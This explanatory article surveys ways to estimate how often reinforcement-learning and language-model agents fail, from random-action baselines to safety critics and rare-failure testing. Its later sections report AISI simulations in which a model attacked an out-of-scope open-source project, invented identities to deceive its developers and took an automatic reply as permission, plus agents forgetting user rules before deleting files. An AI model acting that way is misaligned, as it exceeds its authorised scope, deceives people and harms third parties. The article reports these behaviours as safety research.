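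The proxy may not help if the agent doesn't know what to do. An agent that rates all its actions about equally has a small gap between the best and the worst, so its estimated margin is large. *CARL* (2025), a method for training language-model agents, uses nearly the opposite signal. It treats a state as critical when the agent's choice has high entropy, meaning that several actions look plausible, and it reports that critical states did have higher entropy. Both signals could be right for their own agents, but a proxy that works for one agent can't be assumed to work for another. Even in Pong, where the A3C agent played almost perfectly, its proxy seemed to underestimate how much was at stake at values between 4 and 8.

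### Lost reward and lost ships

A drop in reward is also an imperfect sign of failure. In Beamrider, random actions can lower the score by making the agent miss a target, even when its ship is in no danger. Losing the ship lowers the reward only by the points that the agent would have gone on to earn. With a discount factor of 0.99, points lost 200 steps later count for 13% of their value, so random actions that lead to the loss of the ship much later have little effect on the measure.

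For a safety application, the same experiment would work better with the undiscounted failure penalty as the only reward. The program could then report the hazard under the learned policy and the hazard after n random actions separately, so a supervisor could see whether an agent is already in danger and whether a few mistakes would make the danger worse. The difference between the two hazards would not show whether the agent is already in danger.

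### Large random errors and small realistic ones

A uniformly random action is also an unusual mistake for a trained agent. A robot arm that has learned to pick up a hammer may miss the handle by a centimetre, but it won't swing in an arbitrary direction. In *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference affects which moments look dangerous.

They trained an adversary to add small errors to a robot's actions so that it would fail. Each part of an action ranged from −1 to 1, and the errors were at most 0.2 in one task and 0.005 in the other three. A moment's score is how much the adversary's error worsens the expected outcome. They compared this with several other scores, including the gap between the highest and the average estimated return over all actions. For an agent that always takes its best action and estimates returns correctly, that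 gap equals the true criticality of one random action.

In the hammer task, the adversarial score was highest just before the grasp, when the gripper had to line up with the handle. The best-minus-average gap missed this phase and was highest during contact with the object. Ciftci and colleagues then used each score to decide which moments a robot should practise most when learning from demonstrations. The table gives the success rates over 100 attempts per task.

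| Task | All moments equal | Best-minus-average gap | Adversarial score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stacking cubes | 68% | 74% | 91% |
| Turning a faucet | 39% | 33% | 47% |
| Inserting a peg | 26% | 10% | 25% |
| Hammering a nail | 61% | 67% | 83% |
| Average | 48.5% | 46.0% | 61.5% |

The gap helped in two tasks and hurt in the other two, and on average it was slightly worse than using no score. This is good evidence that sensitivity to arbitrary actions is a poor guide to where small errors matter. It is less clear that the poor results come from using random actions. The gap depends on accurate estimates for every possible action, including ones the robot never takes, and Ciftci and colleagues give this as another reason for its poor results. Grushin and colleagues avoid that problem when they measure true criticality because they play out the random actions, which nobody did in this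 comparison.

The adversarial score is also biased, because it is based on the most harmful small error every time. A robot's real errors are probably less harmful on average, and they may be larger in some situations than in others. Measuring them would require recording how the trained robot departs from the right action, and doing so again whenever its policy changed.

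## Simulated driving and walking, with failures predicted from weaker agents

The better an agent is, the longer it takes to find out where it fails. A random or half-trained agent fails often, so a tester can measure its hazard with little testing. If a good agent tended to fail in the same situations, the tester could find them with the weaker agent and then run the good one only in those situations.

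### The cost of estimating a rare failure

The simplest estimate of hazard is the share of n test episodes that end in failure. If the true hazard is p, this estimate has a relative standard error of √((1 − p)/(np)), so an error of 10% requires

n = 100 · (1 − p)/p

episodes. For a hazard of 0.33, as next to the failure square in Fiorino and colleagues' grid, that is about 200 episodes. For a hazard of 1 in 100,000 it is about 10 million.

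Showing only that a hazard is below some limit takes fewer episodes, but still at least 1/ε for a limit of ε, as Uesato, Kumar and colleagues point out in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018). They imagine a car company for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles without one. The company would have to test its car for at least 100 million miles, and for about 300 million without an accident to be 95% confident. A shorter test can easily miss the problem. After 1/p episodes the chance of having seen no failure is still 37%, and after 2/p episodes it is 14%. (The paper's appendix puts the second figure above 50%, which seems to be a slip.)

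### Learning from earlier versions of the same agent

Uesato and colleagues tested two kinds of simulated agent. One drove a car around a track whose shape changed between episodes, and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body that started in a random standing pose, and failed if the body fell. They evaluated five agents of each kind. The typical driver crashed once in 1,000 episodes, and the typical humanoid fell once in 110,000. Both had trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes.

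Another 300,000 episodes with the finished humanoid would contain about three falls, too few to train a neural network to predict them. The researchers therefore used the episodes from training, when earlier versions had failed more often. For each episode, the network received the starting condition, the stage of training, and the amount of any random noise added to the agent's actions. It learned to predict whether the episode ended in failure.

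These weaker agents were far from random. The researchers left out the beginning of training, when the agents failed very often, and kept only the last 150,000 driving episodes and the last 200,000 humanoid episodes. The results are therefore about agreement between a good agent and somewhat worse versions of it.

To find a failure, they drew a batch of 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses and ran the finished agent on the one with the highest predicted hazard. They repeated this with new batches until the agent failed. They compared this method with two other ways of choosing where to start. The table gives the median number of episodes to the first failure.

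| Starting conditions | Driving | Humanoid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen at random | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Those that led to failures in training | not usable | 10,000 |
| Highest predicted hazard in each batch | 5 | 33 |

The predictor reduced the number of episodes by a factor of 198 for driving and 3,100 for the humanoid. Computing time, including the time to train the network, fell by a factor of 27 for driving and 61 for the humanoid.

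The middle row shows that a single past failure reveals little about the finished agent. The finished humanoid fell from only about one in 10,000 of the poses from which its earlier versions had fallen, and one of the five agents survived them all. For driving, the old failures were no use because the agent had trained on harder tracks, and fewer than 20 of those could occur in the test. The network could still generalize from the harder tracks to the ordinary ones.

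Results for smaller batches allow an estimate of the overlap between predicted and actual failures. With batches of 1,000 poses, finding a fall took a median of 173 episodes. The pose with the highest score in such a batch is nearly always among the top 0.3% of all poses. For its hazard to be as high as 1/173, those 0.3% must account for at least 60% of all falls. With batches of 100 tracks, finding a crash took 23 episodes, so by the same reasoning the top 3% of tracks account for at least 40% of crashes. These figures are approximate because they combine medians over different agents, but they suggest a strong overlap. Many failures could still occur in situations that the network rated as less dangerous.

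### Why a wrong predictor need not bias the estimate

A search for failures does not measure the overall hazard, because the tester has picked the most dangerous starts. Importance sampling corrects for this. The tester draws dangerous starts more often than they would normally occur, and counts each failure with the weight

(normal probability of the start) / (probability of drawing it in the test).

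Suppose 1 track in 100 has a hairpin bend, and the agent crashes on 1% of its attempts at those tracks and never on the others. Its hazard is 1 in 10,000, and ordinary testing needs about a million episodes to estimate that with an error of 10%. If the tester draws hairpin tracks half the time and counts each crash as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of a crash, about 20,000 episodes give the same error.

Suppose the predictor is wrong and rates hairpins as unusually safe, so the tester draws them only once in 1,000 episodes. Each crash then counts as 10. The average estimate over many tests is still 1 in 10,000, because the weights correct for how often the tester draws each track, whether or not the predictor is right. But reaching an error of 10% takes about 10 million episodes, ten times as many as with no predictor.

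An unbiased estimate can still be far off in a short test. With this bad predictor, a test of 20,000 episodes would contain no crash 82% of the time, and the tester would report a hazard of 0. Otherwise, the estimate would be at least five times too high. If the predictor gives hairpins a score of exactly 0, the tester never draws them, and the estimate is 0 however long the test runs. So importance sampling is unbiased only if every start that can lead to failure has some chance of being selected.

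Uesato and colleagues show that the most efficient test samples starting conditions in proportion to their normal probability times the square root of their hazard. With this rule, estimating the hazard to within a factor of three 95% of the time took 750 driving episodes instead of 11,000, and 15,000 humanoid episodes instead of 510,000. These 14-fold and 34-fold reductions are much smaller than those in the search for failures, because an estimate must cover all kinds of failure in proportion, while a search needs to find only one dangerous situation.

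They had several protections against missed failures. A predictor trained on weaker agents usually overestimates hazard, and the humanoid's predictor gave higher scores to poses unlike any in its data. They also suggest running an ordinary random test alongside, and using its result if it finds at least several failures. The combined test would take at most twice as long as random testing alone. But this offers little protection against a rare failure that the predictor misses, since the random test would probably miss it too and the tester would then rely on the predictor.

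### What has to carry over from the weaker agent

Only the relative sizes of the predictions matter for choosing starts. If every prediction is ten times too high, the tester still draws each start as often as it would with correct predictions. Uesato and colleagues give an ideal case in which the hazard is the start's difficulty multiplied by the agent's weakness. A network could then learn the difficulties from a weak agent, and the tester could choose starts well even if the network had seen too few failures to learn how weak the final agent was.

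Real hazards are rarely so simple, and a change of policy can even change their ranking, as it did in Fiorino and colleagues' grid. Something similar could happen in driving if early versions of the agent crashed on sharp bends, while the finished agent handled bends well but took the straights too fast. The researchers acknowledge that their method is insufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like those of the agents in the data.

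Agents from earlier in training are not always weaker, either. They measured the hazard of 50 versions of the humanoid from different points in training, running 160,000 episodes for each, and found that hazard did not fall steadily as training went on. Some late versions failed more often than earlier ones, probably because failures had become too rare for training to correct. When they used random testing to look for the safest version, 36 of the 50 had no failures by the end, so the test could not rank those 36. Using the predictor, they were able to choose a version more than three times as reliable.

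### Safety critics and the policy they measure

Many training methods use a hazard estimate to control an agent while it learns, rather than to test it afterwards. A safety critic is a network that predicts the hazard of an action under some policy. That policy changes during training, so the critic's estimates can go out of date.

In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) train a critic on a practice task where failures are acceptable and then use it to restrict the agent on a more dangerous task. They warn against training the critic on the whole training record. If the record includes the random actions from early training, a careful action may look unsafe because reckless ones followed it. They instead train the critic on episodes in which it has already ruled out dangerous actions.

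The corridor shows how much difference this makes. Suppose the critic rules out any action with a hazard above 0.5. If it learns from an agent that steps left or right with equal probability, it rules out both actions in cell 1, because even a step right leads to cell 2, where the hazard is 0.6. It also rules out stepping left in cells 2 and 3. Now suppose the agent obeys these limits, taking the less dangerous action where both are ruled out. The agent never fails, so a critic that learns from these episodes needs to rule out only the step from cell 1 into the failure state.

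A critic trained on data from one policy, such as a random one, can learn the hazard of another. The update after each step combines what happened with the predicted hazard of the next action. The critic learns the hazard of the recorded behaviour if that action comes from the record, but if it is the action another policy would choose, the critic learns that policy's hazard, as long as the record contains enough similar actions.

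*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) trains the critic to overestimate hazard. Training raises the predicted hazard of actions that the current policy favours and lowers it for actions in the data, so favoured actions that are rare in the data get high estimates. Before each step, the agent samples up to 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest predicted hazard. The method also limits how much the policy can change in one update, because the failure estimates come from the previous policy.

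This limit lets them prove a bound on the new policy's hazard. The bound includes the term

√(2δ) · γ · e / (1 − γ)²,

where δ is the permitted change in the policy, γ is the discount factor and e is the largest change in expected hazard from one step of the new policy. With γ = 0.99 and both δ and e equal to 0.01, the term is 14, which is no use as a limit on a probability. A large enough deliberate overestimate can cancel it, but otherwise the guarantee needs very small updates.

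In five simulated robot tasks, including walking on four legs and pushing a block without toppling it, the method had up to 50% fewer failures than earlier methods, with similar or better rewards. It still had quite a few failures when the permitted hazard was 0, because the critic was inaccurate early in training. The experiments don't test whether a critic trained on a poor policy works for a good one, and the method limits each update to avoid depending on that.

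### A critic that mistakes safe states for dead-ends

*Recovery RL* by Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) uses a task policy to pursue the reward and a recovery policy that takes over whenever the critic predicts too high a hazard. Before the main training begins, the critic and the recovery policy learn from deliberate failures. In the navigation tasks, for example, the researchers placed the robot in different parts of the map and steered it at the nearest obstacle.

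The ratio of successes to failures during training was 2 to 20 times higher than with the next best method in six simulated tasks, and 3 times higher on a real surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles. In the task of lifting a block out of a group without toppling the others, results were much worse without the initial data but only somewhat worse if the critic and the recovery policy stopped learning afterwards. 1,000 recorded steps of initial data were enough. The critic therefore learned a good deal from deliberate failures about how the task policy would fail by accident.

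Zhang and colleagues object to judging states by the task policy, and they single out this critic. The task policy has learned nothing when the critic is first trained, so the critic may treat states that are easy to escape from as dead-ends. They compare it to a beginner who drives off a narrow road several times, concludes that narrow roads are dangerous and never practises on them. But Thananjeyan and colleagues describe their critic as measuring the task and recovery policies combined, so the criticism may apply mainly to the period before training.

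A critic can instead predict failure under the recovery policy. If the system is deterministic and the recovery policy is the best possible, this critic predicts 0 in every state from which escape is possible. If every dead-end leads to failure within H steps and the critic discounts by γ per step, it predicts at least γ^(H − 1) in every dead-end. A threshold just below that value therefore separates dead-ends from escapable states exactly. The task policy's critic may give high predictions in both kinds of state, so no threshold on its predictions is guaranteed to separate them.

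Zhang and colleagues trained their critic on two million recorded steps, half from an ordinary agent in training and half from random actions. They added the random actions because the ordinary agent's failures tended to be similar. They also attached both kinds of critic, each with its recovery policy, to agents that had learned their tasks separately with no regard for safety. The table shows the average reward and the share of steps on which the recovery policy took over.

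| Task | Reward, no critic | Reward, task-policy critic | Reward, recovery critic | Takeovers, task-policy critic | Takeovers, recovery critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StaticEnv | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 42% | 1% |
| DynamicEnv | 17.4 | 1.9 | 18.8 | 67% | 24% |
| PointGoal1 | 12.6 | 5.5 | 10.6 | 55% | 28% |
| CarGoal1 | 16.7 | 0.1 | 8.2 | 61% | 33% |
| DoggoGoal1 | 17.0 | 0.8 | 13.3 | 99% | 78% |

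Without a critic, the agents failed in 4% to 91% of episodes. They failed in at most 12% with the task-policy critic and at most 3% with the recovery critic. Both critics prevented most failures, but the task-policy critic did so by stopping the agent from doing much of its task.

This is the clearest evidence that the level of a hazard estimate doesn't carry over from a weak policy to a strong one. But the two methods also train the critic differently, and the task-policy critic remained cautious when the researchers changed only part of its training. Some of the difference may therefore come from errors about actions missing from the data.

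### Learning from a mixture of past policies

Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, reach an apparently different conclusion. They train a network on the agent's past experience to predict how many steps remain before the agent enters an unsafe state. The network gives a probability for each range of steps, up to a fixed horizon. They then add this prediction to the agent's observations and do not block any actions.

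With CPO, a standard algorithm for learning under constraints, this reduced the number of times a simulated hand dropped a pen during training from 6,667 to 4,797 and raised the final return from 4,154 to 7,176. In simulated driving, the success rate rose from 9% to 47% and the total penalty for collisions during training fell from 2,715 to 1,997. Results for three other algorithms also improved on average, though some gains were small compared with the variation between runs.

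They also compared different sources for the prediction. The probability of failure under the current policy did not help, which they attribute to CPO already estimating it. Predicting the number of steps from the current policy's episodes helped, and adding episodes from past policies helped more. They conclude that a score should describe the state and not the policy, and give the example of driving in the wrong lane, which is unsafe whoever is driving.

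The record is less varied than that suggests. For algorithms like CPO, which learn only from the current policy's actions, the method discards episodes from older policies to keep the data relevant to the current policy. Having more data may also explain part of the improvement. The network's predictions still depend on what the recorded policies did, so they estimate hazard under a mixture of recent policies, not a property of the state alone.

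The result is still compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding. A critic with a threshold blocks useful actions if its estimates are too high. An agent that observes the estimates can learn how much weight to give them, so they may be useful even if only their ranking of the states is correct. Mani and colleagues also moved a network trained on a task with buttons to one with a goal position. When the network was left unchanged, the agent learned faster than with no prediction, but it ended up with a lower return than when the network learned on the new task from the start.

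### Does the ranking carry over?

The closest thing to a direct measurement is of reward rather than hazard. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) built complete tables of states and transitions for 155 deterministic environments, mostly Atari games and other video games. They calculated each action's expected return if all later actions are random. Always taking the action with the highest value of this expected return was optimal in 104 environments (67%). This was true of 84% of the environments that PPO, a popular learning algorithm, could solve, and 40% of the rest.

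Suppose an agent in a deterministic system must avoid failure for a fixed number of steps. If failure is avoidable, the agent will never fail as long as it always takes the action with the lowest random-policy hazard over the remaining steps. This is because an action leaves some chance of surviving random moves exactly when at least one sequence of later actions survives. However, estimating the hazard can take a lot of computation, since only one sequence in billions may survive.

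The rule does not hold when the environment is noisy. Suppose one action leads to a machine that fails 30% of the time whatever the operator does, and another leads to two steps, each with a safe button and a fatal one. The random-policy hazard is 0.3 after the first action and 0.75 after the second, but an operator who knows which buttons are safe will never fail after the second.

Neither result shows where an imperfect trained agent will fail. The best evidence on that is the overlap in Uesato and colleagues' experiments, which covers only late versions of the same agent. None of these studies reports a rank correlation between states' hazards under a weak policy and under a strong one, or under a random policy and under a trained one.

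Measuring such a correlation one state at a time might take millions of episodes with the strong agent for each state. Comparing groups of states would take far fewer. Uesato and colleagues ran 20 million humanoid episodes from random poses to check their estimates, and the accuracy they state implies at least 100 falls. Sorting the poses by a weaker agent's hazard and counting the falls in each group would show how well the two rankings agree. If the weaker agent acted at random, the horizon would have to be short, because a humanoid that moves at random probably falls from almost every pose within a full episode.

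## Language-model agents compared with a random player

Uesato and colleagues could learn from weaker agents because those agents attempted the same task with the same few controls. A language model that operates a computer can carry out long plans that a random agent would never complete, so testing a random agent may not reveal any of the model's failures. This depends largely on what counts as an action, since even a random player can do a lot of harm in a text game with a short menu of choices.

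### Harm in text games

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark (Pan and co-authors, 2023) consists of 134 text games in which the player reads a scene and chooses one of several listed actions. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes three harm measures based on labels on these actions. The violation score counts the scenes in which the player does something unethical, such as deceiving, stealing or killing. Disutility counts the scenes in which the player makes other characters worse off. Power adds up the player's physical energy, money, social influence and influence over other characters' well-being.

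Each harm score is a percentage of the average harm caused by a player that chose at random in 1,000 playthroughs, so a score of 150 means 50% more harm than that average. The scores compare average amounts of harm, not the probability of ever causing any. If nearly every playthrough includes a lie, the hazard of lying is close to 1 for every player, and players differ only in how many lies they tell.

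Mujtaba and colleagues tested several agents on ten of the games, chosen for their wide range of violations. One agent had trained on each game to maximise its points, and another had trained the same way but with a penalty for actions that a classifier predicted to be harmful. They also tested Llama 2, a language model from 2023, with and without an instruction to behave ethically.

| Player | Share of available points | Violations | Power | Disutility |
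| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 12.0% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7% | 162 | 164 | 177 |
| Trained for points, with harm penalty | 27.7% | 106 | 106 | 106 |
| Llama 2 | 12.8% | 104 | 101 | 98 |
| Llama 2, told to be ethical | 12.4% | 97 | 99 | 101 |

The agent trained for points committed 62% more violations than the random player but earned two and a half times as many points. The random player therefore committed about 50% more violations per point. The harm penalty removed most of the agent's extra harm and reduced its points by only 7%, so good play in these games doesn't require much more harm than random play.

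Llama 2 scored close to the random player on everything, including points, so its harm scores near 100 are better evidence of poor play than of good behaviour. The agents played only ten times per game, so the difference between 104 and 97 may be due to chance. These results are also out of date as a guide to language models. Pan and co-authors had used the more capable GPT-4, and the survey *AI Deception* (2023) reports that GPT-4 showed a sharp trade-off between ethical behaviour and success in the games.

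The random player's harm is also far from the minimum. An agent that could see the labels and used them to avoid killing had a killing score of 30. It didn't reach 0, perhaps because some scenes offer no other choice. The agent trained for points scored 162, although killing was not its objective.

A random baseline is informative here because the games include the killing as a menu option. A player does not have to work out how to do it and can choose it in a single action, regardless of skill.

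### A random typist

An agent that uses a computer's keyboard has no such menu. With 95 printable characters to choose from, a random typist produces a given 20-character command on one attempt with probability 1/95²⁰, or about 3 in 10⁴⁰. Ten attempts a second since the Big Bang would give a chance of about 1 in 10²¹ of having typed it. Even if a billion different commands of that length would do the same damage, the chance of typing one of them on a given attempt would be about 3 in 10³¹.

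The hazard is still above zero, so an exact calculation would show that the damage is possible. But nobody could discover this by watching a random typist, and no practical threshold would distinguish the hazard from zero.

### Unrequested attacks in AISI's simulations

On 28 September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), which describes a test of whether OpenAI's models would attack software outside the scope of their task. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that the real target relies on.

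In each run, the model had to solve a difficult cybersecurity challenge on a small network. The instructions listed the parts of the network that were in scope. The public internet was not on the list, but internet access seemed to be available. Most runs began with a summary of earlier attempts, all of which had failed. The summary suggested some next steps but did not mention a supply-chain attack.

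Another language model, usually Anthropic's Opus 5, simulated the responses to the tested model's commands, so no attack could reach a real system. AISI switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such activity to see what the model itself would do. The researchers generated 100 scenarios and ran each five times, with a limit of 200 turns.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports how often models tried to get malicious code into an open-source project that was outside the scope of the task but that they expected to help them solve the challenge. GPT-6 Astra, which was not yet public, did this in 29.2% of runs. It also invented identities to deceive the project's developers. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to insert malicious code in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 in none, though GPT-5.5 ran on fewer scenarios.

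All three models had the same kind of environment and the same keyboard, so the hazard for a random typist would be practically zero in every case. The random baseline therefore doesn't explain any of the difference between the models' rates of 0%, 6.3% and 29.2%.

Another experiment supports the same point within a single model. Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios that had produced the most out-of-scope behaviour in early tests and added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the instructions. Complete attacks by GPT-6 Astra fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49, reducing its hazard by more than four-fifths. The added sentence couldn't affect a random typist, who doesn't read instructions, because it didn't change what was possible in the environment.

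In the same ten scenarios, without the added sentence, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission first in 82% of runs. It always received the same automatic reply, an instruction to proceed using its best judgement, and it treated this as approval in 44% of runs. The two older models never asked for permission.

The rates depend on both a model's willingness and its ability to carry out the attack. Some runs ended with the model stuck at an early stage, so a less capable model could have a lower rate even if it was equally willing. Souly and colleagues treat the rates as lower bounds because some of the stuck runs might have got further with more time.

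OpenAI reports the opposite ranking, with GPT-6 Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Both findings could be correct, because AISI tried to provoke one specific behaviour in its scenarios, and a model may be safer in most situations but more dangerous in a few.

The main doubt about AISI's result is whether GPT-6 Astra attacked because it suspected it was in a simulation. It sometimes gave this as a reason, and it correctly identified some errors in the simulation. But it also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real, and it once called a 64-character string fake because it had miscounted the characters as 63. Souly and colleagues conclude that the suspicion may explain some of the attacks, but they can't say how many.

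The behaviour has also occurred outside simulations. AISI designed the test after agents in one of its evaluations earlier in 2026 took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. That evaluation compared seven models over 122 runs.

### When an action is a whole tool call

Many language-model agents act by calling tools, which are ready-made operations such as "delete this file", instead of typing every character of a command. Choosing among tools at random is much more dangerous than typing at random.

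*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example simple enough to calculate. A user asks the agent to back up a data file and then delete it. The agent has five tools, one each for listing files, computing a file's checksum, making a backup, deleting a file and moving a file into quarantine. It has up to five rounds to finish, and it fails if it deletes the file before backing it up.

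Suppose a random agent calls one tool per round, always on the right file, and the three other tools don't affect the outcome. In each round it deletes with probability 1/5, backs up with probability 1/5 and does something else with probability 3/5. It fails if it deletes before its first backup, and the probability of that within five rounds is

1/5 · (1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + 0.6³ + 0.6⁴) = 0.46.

It completes the task safely 21% of the time, and in the remaining 33% it never deletes the file. The table shows how the hazard changes if the random agent has to supply more of the command. The file's path has 24 characters, and an ordinary typed command to delete the file has 27.

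| What the agent chooses at random | Chance of deleting the file without a backup in five attempts |
| --- | --- |
| One of five tools, with the right file filled in | 0.46 |
| One of five tools and one of ten files | 0.09 |
| One of five tools and every character of the path | 3 in 10⁴⁸ |
| Every character of the typed command | 2 in 10⁵³ |

The file and the damage are the same in every row. The list of actions determines the score, as the list of messages did for the hospital agent, but here it changes the score by more than fifty orders of magnitude.

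Increasing the number of tools from five to ten by adding harmless ones lowers the hazard within five rounds from 0.46 to 0.34. With no limit on rounds, the hazard is 0.5 in both cases, because the agent is equally likely to call the delete tool or the backup tool first.

### Forgotten instructions

Shen and colleagues built 103 tasks like this one, covering email, finance, files and other everyday uses. Each has one sensitive action and a rule that a certain step must come before it. They tested whether an agent still follows the rule after a long, unrelated conversation. The user states the task and the rule, chats with the agent for 56 to 160 messages, and then asks it to resume the task. In one version the user repeats the rule when asking, and in the other the agent has to remember it.

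The table gives percentages of all runs, with five runs of each task. An unsafe run here is one in which the agent completed the task but broke the rule. The last row shows the random agent's results in the file example, so it isn't an average over all the tasks.

| Agent | Unsafe, rule repeated | Unsafe, rule not repeated | Safe, rule not repeated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0 | 12.4 | 76.3 |
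| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.2 | 9.7 | 79.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.2 | 8.9 | 73.6 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.9 | 9.7 | 68.9 |
| Qwen-3.6 | 0.6 | 9.5 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5 | 31.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5 | 25.0 | 3.5 |
| Random tools, file example | 46 | 46 | 21 |

The trained agents seem much safer than an agent that chooses tool calls at random, but GPT-6 Astra was far more dangerous than one that chooses keystrokes at random. The larger models broke the rule in at most 3% of runs when the user repeated it and in about 10% when they had to remember it, while the random agent's hazard is the same in both versions. Llama-3.1-8B also broke the rule less often than the random agent, but this partly reflects incompetence, since half of its runs failed because it couldn't use the tools properly.

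GHOST refers to a narrower event, in which an agent completes a task safely when the user repeats the rule but unsafely when the user doesn't. This happened in 11.5% of GPT-5.5's paired runs (95% confidence interval 6.4% to 17.1%).

### How small risks add up

An agent that works for a long time has many opportunities to break a rule. Shen and colleagues define the hazard at each opportunity as the probability of a violation there, given everything that has happened so far and no earlier violation. If this is at least ε every time, then

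P(at least one violation in n opportunities) ≥ 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε, the minimum chance of failure at each opportunity, is 1%, the probability of failure is at least 9.5% after 10 opportunities and 63% after 100. The opportunities don't have to be independent, because the minimum applies after any history without a failure. The same reasoning gave a robot with constant noise a hazard of 1 over an unlimited horizon.

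An opportunity is a moment at which a violation is possible, not a message or a step. A conversation of 100 messages in which the agent deletes two files has two opportunities, and a hazard of 1% at each gives about a 2% chance of at least one violation in the conversation.

The hazard at each opportunity may also fall over time. Shen and colleagues describe an agent whose hazard is 1/2 at the first opportunity, 1/4 at the second, 1/8 at the third and so on, which gives it a 29% chance of never breaking the rule. They prove that a violation is eventually certain if the minimum hazards add up to infinity, but the hazards in this example do not.

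Even if a violation is certain to happen eventually, it may take a very long time. Suppose the hazard is 1% at the first opportunity, 1/2 of 1% at the second, 1/3 of 1% at the third, and so on. These hazards add up to infinity, so a violation is certain eventually, but the chance that one has occurred reaches 50% only after about 10³⁰ opportunities.

GPT-5.5's 12.4% violation rate is an average over 103 tasks, so it cannot serve as the formula's minimum, which must hold at every opportunity. For ten tasks drawn at random from the benchmark, each resumed after a long conversation without a reminder of the rule, the chance of at least one violation would be 73%. But if the model always broke the rule in 12.4% of the tasks and never in the others, a user who repeated one randomly chosen task ten times would have only a 12.4% chance of seeing a violation. Shen and colleagues present their result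 as a sufficient condition and do not claim that every agent must eventually break a rule.

Because risk accumulates over runs, a low hazard per run is also hard to verify. Shen and colleagues built a safeguard called STAR-Guard, which stores the user's rules, reminds the agent of the relevant ones and checks each tool call before it runs. GPT-5.5 had no unsafe runs in 515 with this safeguard. If the runs were independent, the hazard per run could still be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence, and at that rate the chance of at least one violation in 100 runs is 44%. The uncertainty is larger than this because the runs were five repetitions of the same 103 tasks.

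### How far a capable agent can exceed the baseline

A random baseline does put a limit on other agents, but the limit is rarely useful. If an agent has n actions at each step and T steps, the random policy follows any given sequence of choices with probability 1/nᵀ. Another policy might follow it with probability 1. So for every policy,

hazard ≤ nᵀ · (random-policy hazard).

In a text game with four options at each of three choices, the factor is 64. If a random player causes a certain disaster in 0.1% of games, no player can cause it in more than 6.4%. For 20 keystrokes with 95 possible characters, the factor is about 4 × 10³⁹. Multiplying it by the typist's hazard gives a limit of 1, which is no restriction because no probability can exceed 1.

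The best argument for a random baseline is that it measures how easily an accidental failure can happen in an environment, without assuming anything about what the agent wants or knows. A hazard of 0.46 in the file example means that nothing prevents a careless tool call from destroying the data. If the delete tool did not work until a backup existed, the hazard would be 0 for the random policy and for every other policy that uses those tools. A designer can use the baseline this way before choosing a model.

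The argument against this measure is that a very low hazard under a random policy doesn't help predict what a capable agent will do, and even results from a weaker trained agent may not help much. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which had strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to break into it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and the later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed.

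GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, which puts its success rate above 78% with 95% confidence. A random typist would have scored almost zero and GPT-5.6 Sol did score zero, so neither score indicated that Astra would succeed. AISI had asked the models to break in, so these successes would not count as failures in a safety test, but an agent with this ability could also break in without being asked.

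Some conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a configuration error gave the models better access than AISI had intended. But Engadget reports that AISI believes the results show only the models' minimum capabilities. Better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could improve their performance.

Scenario tests can miss new kinds of failure. AISI based its supply-chain scenarios on past incidents, and Help Net Security quotes AISI's conclusion that finding new kinds of failure remains an open problem. Random action could in principle produce any failure that the available actions allow, including new ones. Searching this way may be practical when the actions are tool calls and the horizon is short, but with keystrokes it would take far too long.
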